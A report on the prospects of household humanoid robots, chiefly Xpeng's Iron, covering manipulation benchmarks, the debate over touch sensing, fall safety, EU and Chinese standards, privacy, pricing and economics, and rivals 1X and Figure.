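Researchers at Stanford University built a broader test called BEHAVIOR-1K, with 1,000 everyday activities in simulated buildings. They chose the activities after asking 1,461 people what they would like a robot to do for them. For a 2025 competition, the organisers picked 50 full-length tasks and supplied 10,000 demonstrations, recorded by people controlling the simulated robot remotely.

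The winning team scored 26% on the BEHAVIOR tasks, according to *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko and colleagues, 2025). The score includes partial credit, so the robot fully completed fewer than 26% of the tasks. The team started from Physical Intelligence's model, which had done well in real homes, but these tasks are longer and many involve several rooms, so small errors had more time to add up. AI models have improved a lot in the year since, so a new entry would probably score higher.

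One of the winners' improvements was a simple rule that reopened the gripper when it closed on nothing, so the robot could try again. The demonstrations contained few failed grasps, so the robot had not learned how to respond to one.

In China, the second World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026 included events for dexterous hands for the first time. Beijing Youth Daily's *人形机器人开启“手足脑”极限挑战* (2026) describes tasks such as opening bottles, weighing powder and building a tower of five blocks that had to stand for five seconds. A member of one team said before the games that five blocks were no problem and his team was working on speed. To train, he wore a glove that let him control the robot's hand and feel the forces on it.

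These results show that robots can already tidy objects and fold some laundry in unfamiliar homes, at least for a few hours with researchers nearby. There is much less evidence that a robot can do a whole day of mixed housework without help, and even less that a two-legged robot can.

### Is touch the missing ingredient?

Rodney Brooks argues that robots cannot learn dexterity from video. He cites experiments by the Swedish neuroscientist Roland Johansson, who filmed a person taking a match from a box and lighting it. After an anaesthetic numbed the fingertips, the same person took about four times as long and fumbled repeatedly, even though their eyes, muscles and knowledge of matches had not changed.

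Brooks adds that the smooth skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, including around 1,000 in each fingertip. The total is about 45 times the number Xpeng has put in one of Iron's hands. The comparison is rough, because a robot may not need as many sensors as a person, and a good sensor can measure more than a single nerve ending.

Brooks's second argument is that machine learning succeeded in speech and vision by building on earlier engineering. Engineers had worked for decades on capturing sound and images in a form that preserves what people need to hear and see. Touch has no similar tradition, he says, so researchers don't yet know what to record.

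People who expect larger models and more training data to be enough can cite Physical Intelligence's robot, which folded laundry with grippers that had no sense of touch. Its wrist cameras captured the cloth stretching and bunching up, which gave the model some of the information that touch would have provided. And if a person can fold a shirt by remotely controlling a robot, without feeling anything, the camera images must contain enough information for that job, and a model could in principle learn to use it.

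Generalist, another American robotics company, is relying on much more data. In *GEN-0* (2025), it reported training on more than 270,000 hours of recordings of people and machines handling real objects, several hundred times the household data behind *π0.5*. It said that results improved predictably as data and models grew. But steady improvement on the company's own measures does not guarantee that errors will become rare enough for a home, and the reliability calculation is very sensitive to the last few percentage points of the success rate.

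Wang Xingxing, who heads the Chinese robot maker Unitree, goes further, saying that general-purpose large models may "punch through" physical AI, according to a headline linked from Caixin's *何小鹏：通用大模型难以解决物理AI所有难题* (2026). That would reduce the need for models built specially for robots.

He Xiaopeng disagrees, according to the same article. He thinks large models can expand what robots can do, but that physical AI also has to be safe, affordable and reliable. On this question he is closer to Brooks than to Wang. Other Chinese companies also seem to think touch is important. Beijing Youth Daily names Robotera, Spirit AI and PaXini among those investing heavily in touch sensing.

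Brooks is probably right about some chores and too pessimistic about others. A robot can pick toys off the floor or fold towels mostly by sight, and it can redo a bad fold without doing any harm. Washing the inside of a wine glass is harder because the hand blocks the camera's view and a little too much force breaks the glass. Buttoning a child's coat or finding keys at the bottom of a bag also depends heavily on touch. A household robot could therefore become useful before anyone settles the dispute, but the family would still have to do the chores that require a delicate touch.

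Xpeng has put touch sensors in the robot from the start, which makes sense whichever side is right. Iron will already have the hardware to collect the data if touch turns out to be essential, and Xpeng will just have paid for some sensors it didn't need if cameras are enough. Eastmoney reports that He Xiaopeng hopes to show progress on touch at the company's next technology day. A useful demonstration would show Iron, in one take, folding and putting away an ordinary basket of washing from someone else's home, with a count of how often a person had to help.

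## Safety, law and privacy when a humanoid lives with people

Cutting the power usually makes an industrial robot arm safer, because brakes lock its joints in place, but it makes a standing humanoid more dangerous. Iron's motors constantly correct its posture, and if they suddenly lost power, the robot would crumple or topple over.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, a standard for robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". For now, anyone who uses a two-legged robot bears the risk of injury and damage from its falls, according to AgriTechTomorrow's *International robotic safety conference 2025* (2026).

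### How hard Iron would fall

The energy of a fall is the robot's mass times gravity times the distance its centre of mass drops. Iron weighs 62 kg. If its centre of mass starts 0.9 metres above the floor and ends at 0.1 metres, it drops 0.8 metres:

62 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.8 m ≈ 490 joules

If Iron toppled like a stiff pole, it would land with the same energy as a 10-kilogram sack dropped from five metres. Its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second, or 25 km/h. From a lean of five degrees, the fall would take little more than a second.

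The harm to a person depends on where the robot lands and how quickly it stops. If someone's body absorbed all 490 joules over ten centimetres, the average force would be 4,900 newtons, about the weight of half a tonne. In most falls the floor, the furniture and the robot's own frame would absorb much of the energy. But a two-year-old weighs less than a fifth as much as Iron, and even part of that energy could seriously injure or kill a small child. A cat would usually get out of the way, though an old or sleeping one might not. The fall would probably damage the robot too, especially its fingers and neck.

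An adult of the same weight falls with just as much energy, but people put out their hands, are softer than a steel skeleton, and usually try to avoid landing on a baby.

A robot half Iron's height would be much safer, though it couldn't reach most kitchen cupboards. With the same proportions as Iron, it would weigh about 8 kg and its centre of mass would drop only 0.4 metres, so it would fall with about 30 joules, a sixteenth of the energy of Iron's fall.

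### Iron's protections

Xpeng listed Iron's safety features at AI Day in November 2026, and Phoenix Technology and Gasgoo reported them. Xpeng gave little engineering detail, so the middle column describes how such systems generally work.

| Protection | How it should work | What could defeat it at home |
|---|---|---|
| Balance recovery | The robot shifts its weight or takes a step to stay upright | A toy or a wall where its foot needs to go |
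| Soft collapse | It bends its knees and sinks down instead of toppling | A complete loss of power |
| Contact-force control | Its joints sense resistance and push less hard | Its full weight landing on someone |
| Protection against trapped fingers | A closing joint reacts within milliseconds when it meets resistance | A small finger that offers little resistance |
| Emergency braking | It detects a person in its path and stops | A child running out from behind a door |
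| Emergency stop | Someone uses an app, a physical button or a remote control | Nobody close enough to react |
| Solid-state battery | Its cells should be less likely to leak or catch fire | A crushed cell or a faulty charger |
| Soft covering | It spreads a knock over a larger area and a longer time | A fall heavy enough to squash it flat |

Balance recovery matters most because it prevents the fall. To recover from a push, a robot has to step roughly where its body is heading. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres up and the push gives it a speed of one metre per second, the foot has to land about 30 centimetres away. That much clear floor is nearly always available in a showroom but may not be in a narrow bathroom.

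If Iron can't regain its balance, bending its knees lets the leg motors slow the descent. Lowering the centre of mass by 0.4 metres this way would leave about half of the fall's 490 joules. Iron also has duplicate communication channels, so one broken connection shouldn't disable it, and it checks itself for damage after a fall. But a soft collapse needs powered motors, so an emergency stop that cut the power at once would prevent it. Neither Phoenix Technology nor Gasgoo explains whether Iron's stops do this or first lower the robot into a crouch.

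Iron can brake to a halt in as little as one second. If it slowed evenly over that second from its top speed of two metres per second, it would travel another metre. From 0.5 metres per second, it would travel 25 centimetres, and its kinetic energy before braking would be about 8 joules instead of 124. Walking slowly makes collisions much less dangerous but barely reduces the energy of a fall.

Some features could help in one situation and cause harm in another. For example, Iron keeps its grip in a collision, which is useful if it is carrying a pan of soup but dangerous if it is holding a child's wrist.

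The battery stores far more energy than a fall releases. A one-kilowatt-hour pack, for example, would hold 3.6 million joules. Xpeng has also had little time to see how its solid-state cells age in daily use. By late October it had completed only small-scale production, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Starts Small-Scale Production of Solid-State Battery for Humanoid Robots* (2026).

No public evidence shows that anyone outside Xpeng has tested any of these protections. The tests Phoenix Technology mentions are Xpeng's own, and neither report names a safety certificate or an outside laboratory. A convincing test would involve pushing Iron hundreds of times on rugs, wet tiles and stairs, with a toddler-sized crash-test dummy beside it.

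### Which rules cover a private home

Standards for such tests lag behind the robots. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, with less work on cybersecurity, standards and social questions. The table shows the main rules that could apply to Iron.

| Rule | Status | Private homes |
|---|---|---|
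| ISO 13482 | 2014 edition; revision awaiting approval in June 2026 | Covered |
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft in June 2026 | Excluded |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Probably covered, in general terms |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI built into products | Applies from 2 August 2028 | Covered if the robot's AI counts as high-risk |
| China's first six humanoid standards | In force from 1 April 2027 | No specific rules for homes reported |
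| China's nine mandatory standards | Proposed in December 2026 | The ethics standard would cover home care |

The safety standard ISO 13482 is the closest fit for a household robot. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots. The revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers personal and commercial use and sets requirements for physical contact with people. The draft ISO 25785-1 covers robots that must balance to stay upright, but only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, which leaves out homes and Xpeng's showrooms. For household robots, it refers readers to ISO 13482, so neither standard specifically covers a balancing robot in a home.

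Even the workplace standard will probably not be finished until mid-2028. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in developing the standard, reports that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline.

Xpeng can't wait for the standards in Europe, because the Machinery Regulation takes effect in January 2027 and the global rollout is due in the second half of that year. A Northern Ireland Assembly paper confirms that this date still stands after the EU amended the regulation in 2026. The regulation addresses software, autonomous systems, cybersecurity and AI, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. It leaves some household appliances to other EU laws on electrical and radio equipment, so lawyers may disagree about which law covers a robot sold only for chores.

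EU law is usually paired with harmonised standards, and a manufacturer that follows them can presume that its product complies. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported in September that ISO had not yet published any of five texts intended for humanoid and legged robots. Without harmonised standards, manufacturers must still assess the risks using current technical standards, and should also consider the state of science to avoid liability, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). Xpeng could therefore sell Iron in Europe before the standards exist, but it would have to make its own case that the robot is safe.

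The EU has also postponed its AI rules. The Council of the EU's *Timeline simplification omnibus packages* gives August 2028 as the date when the rules for high-risk AI built into products will apply, during the period when Xpeng might start planning for homes.

### China's standards

China's market regulator has approved national standards for humanoid robots, five on technical requirements and one on simulation testing, according to *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026), from the state broadcaster CCTV. *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), from Beijing Daily, reports that under the standards, a humanoid near people should walk at no more than 0.5 metres per second, about half an adult's strolling pace. It should also succeed in at least 90% of attempts to grasp a rigid object with one arm, and 85% for objects that deform or break easily.

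The speed limit would help in homes, but the grasping targets are low for housework. A robot that barely met the second grasping target would fail to grasp six of 40 glasses on the first attempt. E Lei, who heads standards at the centre that led work on the motion-control part, says the figures are minimums.

The more important rules for homes are at an earlier stage. On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) proposed nine mandatory standards for humanoids. MIIT's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026) invites comments on the plan to draft them, so the final requirements don't exist yet. They will cover areas including electrical and mechanical safety, chargers, sensitive personal data and ethics, according to *Humanoid robot ethics standard* (Stan, 2026). Each standard will take 18 months to develop, AiSeek's *China’s humanoid-robot draft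 proposes one-touch emotional-mode control* (2026) reports. If drafting starts in January 2027, the standards would be ready around July 2028, and manufacturers might then get extra time to comply.

The ethics standard would apply to close work with people, including home care, elderly care and childcare. Robots would have to make clear that they are robots whenever they are switched on, and ask users to confirm before intimate physical contact. They would need a one-touch way to turn off their emotional mode, and would not be allowed to encourage emotional dependence.

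These limits could affect Iron more than most robots. He Xiaopeng presents emotional value as one of Iron's five main qualities and says the robot remembers people and understands them better the longer they interact. Xpeng calls it a "helper and companion" on its website. The company could probably comply by changing the software, but it would have to show where friendly conversation starts to encourage dependence.

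China's science ministry issued separate ethical guidelines for robot research on 30 November. They call for ways to suspend, adjust or terminate a robot's operation when necessary, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). A humanoid can fall when it is shut off, so the requirement should also cover how to get the robot safely to the floor.

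### Cameras and microphones in the home

A household robot needs to see and hear to do its chores, but it will capture much more than those chores require. Iron's four cameras and nine microphones could record medicine on a bedside table, a family argument or a visitor who had not agreed to be recorded. Unlike a fixed security camera, which covers one room, Iron can walk through the whole home and map it.

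In 2025, Xpeng promised that private data would stay on the robot. TechNode's *XPeng unveils new IRON humanoid robot with full solid state battery* (2025) reports that the company called this a "Fourth Law", an allusion to Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. The promise is technically plausible because Iron does most of its computing on its own chips and can navigate offline. In 2026, Xpeng added that the robot has a dedicated security key. Such a key can protect stored data from thieves, but it doesn't stop the manufacturer from designing software that uploads the data.

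Some of Xpeng's other plans are harder to reconcile with the promise. The company wants Iron to learn from everyday use, and He Xiaopeng plans to charge for software and tokens, the small units of data that AI models process. Xpeng also wants to let outside developers sell skills for the robot. If Iron failed to pick up a glass in someone's kitchen, a recording of the attempt would be the most useful training example, but it might also show the family.

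Xpeng could reconcile these plans in several ways. It could keep household recordings on the robot and train its models only on data from stores and its data factory, but the robot would improve at housework more slowly. It could let the robot learn locally and send only the changes to its model back to Xpeng. This method, federated learning, reveals much less than video, although researchers have shown that the changes can sometimes leak information about the original data. Or Xpeng could ask families for permission to upload selected recordings, in which case some private data would leave the robot.

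If Xpeng counts only faces and voices as private, it could upload a blurred, silent video of someone's bedroom and still claim to keep its privacy promise. Outside researchers could partly check what an Iron uploads by connecting it to a monitored network and measuring how much data it sends, even if the contents were encrypted.

China's proposed ethics standard would make some protections compulsory. Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026) lists informed consent, automatic protection in private settings, encrypted biometric data, time limits on stored data, and permanent deletion when the robot is scrapped. The standard might be weaker than Xpeng's promise, since it could allow uploads with consent. Another proposed standard covers data recording, which could conflict with the deletion rules because investigators need recordings to find out why a robot fell on someone.

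Privacy concerns can also block a robot's sale in a country. In July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission added foreign-made advanced robots, including humanoids that collect detailed information about their surroundings, to its list of security risks. Le Fil Robotique's *Les restrictions de la FCC sur les robots pourraient accélérer le passage* (2026) reports that new models can't get the authorisation they generally need for sale in the United States.

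### Would these problems delay home use?

Safety, legal and privacy concerns would probably limit the first home trials but not prevent them. None of the Chinese or European rules above bans a small trial before 2029. Xpeng could choose homes without young children or stairs, keep Iron's speed below 0.5 metres per second and have it sit down between jobs. Families who dislike the cameras could decline to take part.

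Accidents that are rare for any one robot become frequent when many households have one. Suppose that each robot walks for two hours a day, falls once per 1,000 hours of walking, and hits someone in one fall out of 100. Someone would be hit about every four months with 400 robots in homes, and every five days with 10,000.

Falls are therefore likely to delay broad adoption beyond the first trials, even if Iron learns to do the chores. Xpeng would have to make falls much rarer or build a lighter or more stable robot, and neither is likely to be quick. The law adds a smaller delay, because if China's mandatory standards arrive in mid-2028, a company that sells large numbers of household robots before then risks having to redesign them. Privacy is more likely to slow Iron's learning than to stop its sale, because the recordings most useful for teaching it housework are the ones Xpeng has promised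 to keep in the home.

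## What Iron will cost and who can buy it

Xpeng will announce Iron's price at the official launch in the second quarter of 2027. In an interview Bloomberg published on 1 December 2026, He Xiaopeng said the robot would cost more than 300,000 yuan, or about $45,000. He expected a profit margin of around 50% and said robots would earn Xpeng more than cars within three to five years.

The price is similar to that of the GX, one of Xpeng's premium cars. Brian Gu had hinted at a lower price on 26 November, when he told Bloomberg TV that the robot could cost close to the median selling price of an electric car, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. Xpeng's own cars start at roughly 120,000 to 310,000 yuan, so He Xiaopeng's minimum is near the top of that range. Judging by the company's published revenue, the average Xpeng car brought in only about 180,000 yuan in the third quarter. Gu's and He Xiaopeng's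 statements may still agree if Gu was thinking of Europe or the United States, where electric cars cost more than in China.

### What a 50% margin implies

He Xiaopeng described the robot's margin as nearly four times that of the car business. Four times Xpeng's car gross margin of 13.1% is about 52%, so he was probably talking about gross margin, which excludes research and office costs. A robot that sells for 300,000 yuan would then cost about half that to produce, leaving a gross profit of about 150,000 yuan. Xpeng made a gross profit of about 24,000 yuan per car in the third quarter, so one robot would earn about as much as six cars.

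If Xpeng made a gross profit of 150,000 yuan on each robot, it would have to sell about 20,000 a year just to cover its robot research at the 2026 level of nearly 3 billion yuan. He Xiaopeng nevertheless told Sun at the Guangzhou Auto Show that he expects Iron to make a good profit within a year of mass production. To do so after research costs, Xpeng would have to meet Gu's goal of selling tens of thousands of robots almost immediately.

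He Xiaopeng had sounded less certain on the company's 16 November earnings call. *小鹏集团三季度净亏8.7亿元，机器人明年将进门店试用* (Sun, 2026) reports that he said the robot's business model still needed exploring. That makes a good first-year profit hard to forecast. He also named quality, safety and the ability to work in varied real settings as the main challenges of the next two years.

His forecast that robots will overtake cars could refer to gross or net profit. Xpeng's cars earned a gross profit of about 2.8 billion yuan in the third quarter, or 11.3 billion at an annual rate. Matching that would take about 75,000 robots a year, and more if car sales keep growing. Net profit from cars would be much easier to exceed, because the group as a whole still loses money. If the car business only broke even, any net profit from robots would be enough.

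He Xiaopeng said in August that good humanoids are so scarce that their price and gross profit should be far above a car's, according to Sina Finance's *何小鹏：人形机器人单台毛利或远超汽车*. Mass production would weaken that argument, because robots will stop being scarce if Xpeng and its rivals build as many as they plan. Lower margins would help households, since Xpeng could cut the price to 200,000 yuan at the same production cost and still keep a gross margin of 25%.

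### Subscriptions, tokens and extra skills

In addition to the purchase price, Xpeng plans to sell subscriptions for software and AI use, and to charge for what Zhou calls scenario services. These are probably packages for a particular job, such as receiving visitors. The company has not published prices for the subscriptions or services.

Xpeng would measure AI use in tokens. A customer might buy a monthly allowance, like mobile data, and a robot that talked to visitors all day would use it up faster than one that occasionally carried a parcel. Token charges make sense when a model runs on servers that Xpeng has to pay for, but they are harder to justify for work that Iron does on its own chips, which the customer has already bought.

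Xpeng also intends to turn its advanced driving software for cars into a paid subscription in 2027, according to Phoenix Finance's *何小鹏：未来3到5年小鹏人形机器人赚的钱将超过汽车主业* (2026). A driver who cancels can still drive the car by hand, but a robot's owner may have no such option. Xpeng has not explained which of Iron's abilities would work without a subscription.

Customers will also be able to pay for extra skills from outside developers. A museum, for example, might buy a skill for leading school groups. Selling the same skill to many customers could spread its development cost. But developers will want to see many robots in homes before they invest in household skills, and families will want to see those skills before they buy a robot.

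### Where 98% of the robots will go

He Xiaopeng told Bloomberg that outside commercial partners would use about 98% of the robots Xpeng plans to build. Reports differ on who gets the rest. Modern Robotics & A.I. contrasts the partners with consumers, which suggests that the other 2% are for private buyers.

The Chinese reports closest to the interview say the robots are for partners and not for Xpeng's own operations. They are a Phoenix Technology article, which Eastmoney reprinted on 1 December, and the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *小鵬料機械人利潤5年內超過汽車*, which says "not for own use". This version is more likely to be right, because two outlets give it and because people often expect a carmaker to use its robots in its own factories.

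The remaining 2% is therefore for Xpeng's own use, which leaves none for households. A trial in homes would have to take robots from that 2%, which also supplies Xpeng's stores, or use robots that a partner had bought. For example, a company that runs flats for elderly people could place some with its residents, though Xpeng has announced no such arrangement. Xpeng could also change the planned 98% share once a household version is ready.

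Eastmoney also reports that Xpeng will deliver Iron "to the public" in 2027, which most likely means to anyone outside Xpeng, not necessarily to private buyers. Huang (2026) reports in *何小鹏：预计11月月销将首次超6万辆，人形机器人明年二季度对外发布* that the second-quarter launch is for outside commercial customers, and Sun reports that Gu expects sales outside the company in the second half of the year.

On the earnings call, He Xiaopeng said he would rather sell a standard product to small and medium-sized businesses, and in future to individuals and households, than depend on custom projects for large companies. That would help families, because a robot built for one large client's warehouse would be little use in a kitchen.

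### Iron against a cleaner and a shop guide

A price of 300,000 yuan works out to 5,000 yuan a month over five years, or about 8,300 if the robot lasted only three years.

The table compares a 30-day month in a home where Iron works four hours a day with one in a shop that is open ten hours a day. The subscription and repair costs are assumptions, since Xpeng has published neither. The electricity costs are based on an assumed one kilowatt-hour per charge, at 0.6 yuan.

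| Monthly cost over five years | Home | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 5,000 yuan | 5,000 yuan |
| Subscription (assumed) | 1,000 yuan | 1,000 yuan |
| Repairs, at 10% of the price a year (assumed) | 2,500 yuan | 2,500 yuan |
| Electricity | 50 yuan | 100 yuan |
| **Total** | **8,550 yuan** | **8,600 yuan** |
| Hours of work | 120 | 250 |
| **Cost per hour** | **71 yuan** | **34 yuan** |

Pay for domestic help varies widely between Chinese cities, so this comparison assumes that a cleaner charges 40 yuan an hour and a live-in helper costs 8,000 yuan a month. The cleaner would work the same 120 hours for 4,800 yuan, less than the robot's purchase cost alone. The live-in helper would cost slightly less than the robot's full cost of 8,550 yuan and could also cook and look after children, two jobs He Xiaopeng expects the first household version to struggle with.

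Many families need much less help than that. Ten hours of cleaning a week at 40 yuan an hour would cost about 104,000 yuan over five years. Iron would have to sell for about a third of the minimum price to match that, even if it never needed a repair or a subscription. Xpeng would lose money at that price if each robot costs 150,000 yuan to produce.

People consider more than hourly cost when they buy things. Many families own a 300,000-yuan car that is parked most of the day. Some would pay extra for a helper that works at night, or to avoid having a stranger in the house. Those buyers could make up a small early market, but most households would buy the robot only if its price fell a long way and it did nearly all the work they now pay for.

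Iron is better value for a shop because it works longer hours there. Charging breaks limit Iron to working 82% of the time. If it starts a ten-hour day with a full battery, it can work for eight hours and 20 minutes, with five breaks for charging. A shop that wanted a guide on duty all the time would need a second robot or an employee to cover the breaks.

Iron's 250 hours a month equal those of about 1.4 full-time guides working 176 hours each. If it did the job as well as they do, it would pay for itself wherever a guide costs the employer more than about 6,000 yuan a month.

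The break-even wage rises quickly with the time staff spend looking after the robot. If an employee had to help Iron for one hour a day, the robot would save only 220 hours a month, and the break-even wage would be nearly 6,900 yuan. At three hours a day, it would be about 9,500 yuan.

Some of a shop guide's work is also hard to replace. A good salesperson notices when a customer is hesitating and can arrange a discount, and one extra car sold may be worth more than a month of saved wages. A robot may attract visitors because it is new, but that advantage will fade as more shops have one.

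These figures support He Xiaopeng's decision to use Iron first as a guide in shops and museums. He told Bloomberg that this work makes more economic sense than factory jobs for now, and that industrial work will follow.

### How much demand there is

He Xiaopeng estimates that the world market for advanced robots may now be only tens of thousands of units. If it were 30,000 robots at 300,000 yuan each, the market would be worth 9 billion yuan, well under half of Xpeng's revenue in the third quarter alone. Even if Xpeng made every sale, it would fall far short of the 75,000 robots it would need to sell each year to match the gross profit on its cars.

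The company therefore needs the market to grow quickly. Xpeng thinks Iron could outsell the most popular premium cars and bring in more gross profit, Huang reports. Xpeng delivered more than 20,000 of its premium GX cars in the third quarter, so even matching that pace would take over 80,000 robots a year. Gu thinks robot deliveries could one day exceed Xpeng's car deliveries, which reached 60,041 in November, according to Securities Times.

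Xpeng has disclosed no outside orders for Iron. Its agreements with suppliers only commit it to buying parts. The lack of orders is not alarming before the launch, since customers don't yet know the price or how well the robot works. But Xpeng announced nearly 4,000 orders for the GX in the Middle East before it had published a price there, so it would probably have mentioned any large order for Iron. Orders from companies with no stake in Xpeng, followed by repeat orders a few months later, would be much better evidence of demand than the profit forecasts.

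### Selling Iron abroad

He Xiaopeng told Bloomberg that robots face fewer supply and regulatory limits than expanding car production would. A day after the interview appeared, Xpeng explained how new Chinese export controls would affect Iron. The controls cover certain items related to legged robots and take effect on 29 December 2026.

Gu Jie, an Xpeng vice-president, said that the company had checked Iron against the rules and that its key specifications complied. Gu said exports of complete robots would be unaffected and global deliveries would still begin in the second half of 2027. This is Xpeng's own reading of the rules, and it covers only the current product. The company would have to check again if a later version had stronger joints or more advanced software.

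A statement about complete robots does not settle whether export controls apply to spare parts. If a shop in Germany needed a new joint or hand for a broken Iron, and the controls covered that part, Xpeng might need an export licence to send it. The company could stock parts in Europe, but it would still have to export them from China first.

Xpeng's plans for Europe are the most developed of its foreign plans. At the Paris event in October, He Xiaopeng said that promotion in Europe would start in the second half of 2027, according to TechNode. Promotion could mean demonstrations and taking orders, with deliveries later. Iron would again go to shops and shopping centres first, and to homes later. Iron already speaks English and German, and He Xiaopeng says Xpeng designed it with foreign safety and privacy rules in mind, Eastmoney reports.

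Xpeng could try Iron in its own showrooms abroad, as in China. It expects to have more than 1,000 stores outside China in 2027, and Gu expects Europe to remain its largest foreign market for cars. The company has not published a European price. Shipping, taxes and local repair centres could make the robot more expensive in Europe than in China, though higher European wages would make it easier for a shop to recover the cost.

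Xpeng effectively cannot sell Iron in the United States for now, because the Federal Communications Commission restricted foreign-made humanoids in July 2026. The restrictions would still cover a version that worked offline and stored all its recordings on the robot, because it would still be foreign-made.

American rules could also affect robots that Xpeng sells in China, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes Xpeng's Turing chips and the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips. He Xiaopeng says an internal review found almost no effect on Xpeng's AI research, and that both companies are optimistic about working together. Iron needs few chips compared with the cars, since 20,000 robots would use only 60,000 chips. If chips ran short, though, Xpeng would have to choose between making robots and making the cars whose sales fund them.

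## Rivals that aim at homes early

Xpeng plans to put Iron in shops before homes. The Californian companies 1X and Figure have been trying to enter homes more directly since 2025, so their progress is a good check on Gu's forecast of one to two years. 1X is selling a household robot that still needs a person's help with many chores, while Figure is waiting to release its robot until it can work alone.

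### 1X and Neo

1X opened orders for Neo, a soft-bodied humanoid about as tall as Iron, on 28 October 2025. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) lists it at $20,000 with priority delivery in 2026, or $499 a month with later delivery. 1X planned to deliver mainly in the United States at first, and in other countries from 2027. The monthly plan requires a six-month commitment (Merritt, 2025, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*). Monthly payments would take 40 months to reach the purchase price, so renting looks safer for anyone who expects a much better robot within three years.

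1X has since started production at a factory in Hayward, California, and promised to deliver the first robots to private customers by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. The company aims to build 10,000 in the first year, or about 40 per working day. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* reports that the first robots built went to 1X's own laboratory and home-testing programme.

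It is unclear whether any customer has a Neo yet. In late October 2026 the Russian technology magazine Computerra announced in a headline that humanoids had finally arrived in flats, but in its summary it reported only that Neo is on sale and that an operator in a virtual-reality headset controls it. 1X doesn't appear to have published any delivery figures by early December.

The company therefore has until 31 December to keep its promise to customers. If it does, it will have delivered up to 14 months after taking orders. In March 2025 its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, had already told TechCrunch that 1X would test an earlier version of Neo in a few hundred to a few thousand homes by the end of that year. 1X has not shown that it reached that number, and if it still has not done so, that plan is about 11 months behind.

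Neo's abilities on delivery are modest. According to the launch statement, from the first day it can open the door to guests, fetch items and turn off the lights at night. 1X also advertises folding laundry, organising shelves and tidying, but doesn't specify how much of this Neo does by itself. The owner can book a 1X employee, called an Expert, to guide the robot remotely through any chore it can't do alone.

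Independent testing has been limited, and little of it has taken place in real homes. Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried Neo at 1X before the launch, with an operator controlling it throughout. It took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. In other early demonstrations, Neo worked slowly, had limited autonomy and had trouble balancing, according to Particle News' *1X opens preorders for NEO*.

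The hands have improved since then. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, describes touch sensing, grip-force control and water resistance, all useful for washing up, but concludes that Neo still can't do everyday chores reliably on its own. TIME's *1X Neo* (2026) named the robot one of the year's best inventions in October, though such an award doesn't show that it can do housework unattended.

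Neo's body suits a home better than Iron's. It weighs 30 kg, less than half as much as Iron, so a fall in which its centre of mass dropped 0.8 metres would release about 235 joules, compared with 490 for Iron. Its motors pull on tendon-like cords, which makes its limbs yield more when they touch someone. The manufacturer says Neo runs for about four hours on a charge (Mchunu, 2026, *1X NEO Review (2026)*), compared with an hour and a half for Iron.

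### The remote operator

The owner decides when an operator may take over a Neo. According to The Robot Report, owners can also mark areas where the robot must never go and have the software blur people's faces.

This arrangement lets 1X sell a robot before its AI is ready. eWeek's *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* describes the arrangement as a way to learn from many different homes. 1X can also train on the correction from each intervention, as Physical Intelligence did to make its laundry-folding robot more reliable.

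But if an operator costs 1X $20 an hour, 25 hours of help a month, or 50 minutes a day, would use up the whole $499 monthly subscription before 1X had paid for the robot itself.

The number of operators 1X needs depends on how quickly Neo learns. If 10,000 robots each worked two hours a day under full remote control, 1X would need 2,500 operators working eight-hour shifts. If each robot needed only five minutes of help per hour of work, about 210 would be enough in theory, but somewhat more in practice because many families would want their chores done at the same time. In *1X Teleoperated Home Robot Service*, the investment research firm Sacra expects operators to move from doing the work to catching unusual cases.

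Xpeng could use the same method to put Iron in homes earlier than its AI alone would allow. Gu's forecast that Iron will "enter homes" leaves this possible because it doesn't specify who would control the robot. But an operator has to see inside the home. Unless Xpeng made an exception for customers who agree, this would break its promise that private data stays on the robot. Families who want a robot to avoid having a stranger in the house might also object to a stranger watching through its cameras.

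### Figure and its 30 rented homes

Unlike most companies, Figure moved its first home date earlier. In early 2025 it expected to test its robot in homes two years later, then brought the tests forward to the same year, according to EMARKETER's *Figure AI to start testing humanoid robots in homes*. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock, said this was because Helix, the company's vision-language-action model, was advancing faster than anyone there had expected. New Atlas' *Figure's humanoid robots will take on your household chores this year* (2025) called the planned trial an alpha test, an early test of an unfinished product.

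New Equipment Digest's *Another Robot Wants to Do Your Laundry* reports that Adcock put a robot in his own house. That keeps the promise only in a narrow sense, because he founded Figure and is not an ordinary customer. Figure published its first broad home test on 17 September 2026, eight and a half months after the end of 2025.

For that test, Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in its current robot, Figure 03, with a new model called Helix 2.5. The robot had to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. According to Tencent Technology's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, and a towel counted only if it ended up fully folded in the basket. Figure gave no credit for partly finished work and counted a trial as a failure if a person had to step in for safety.

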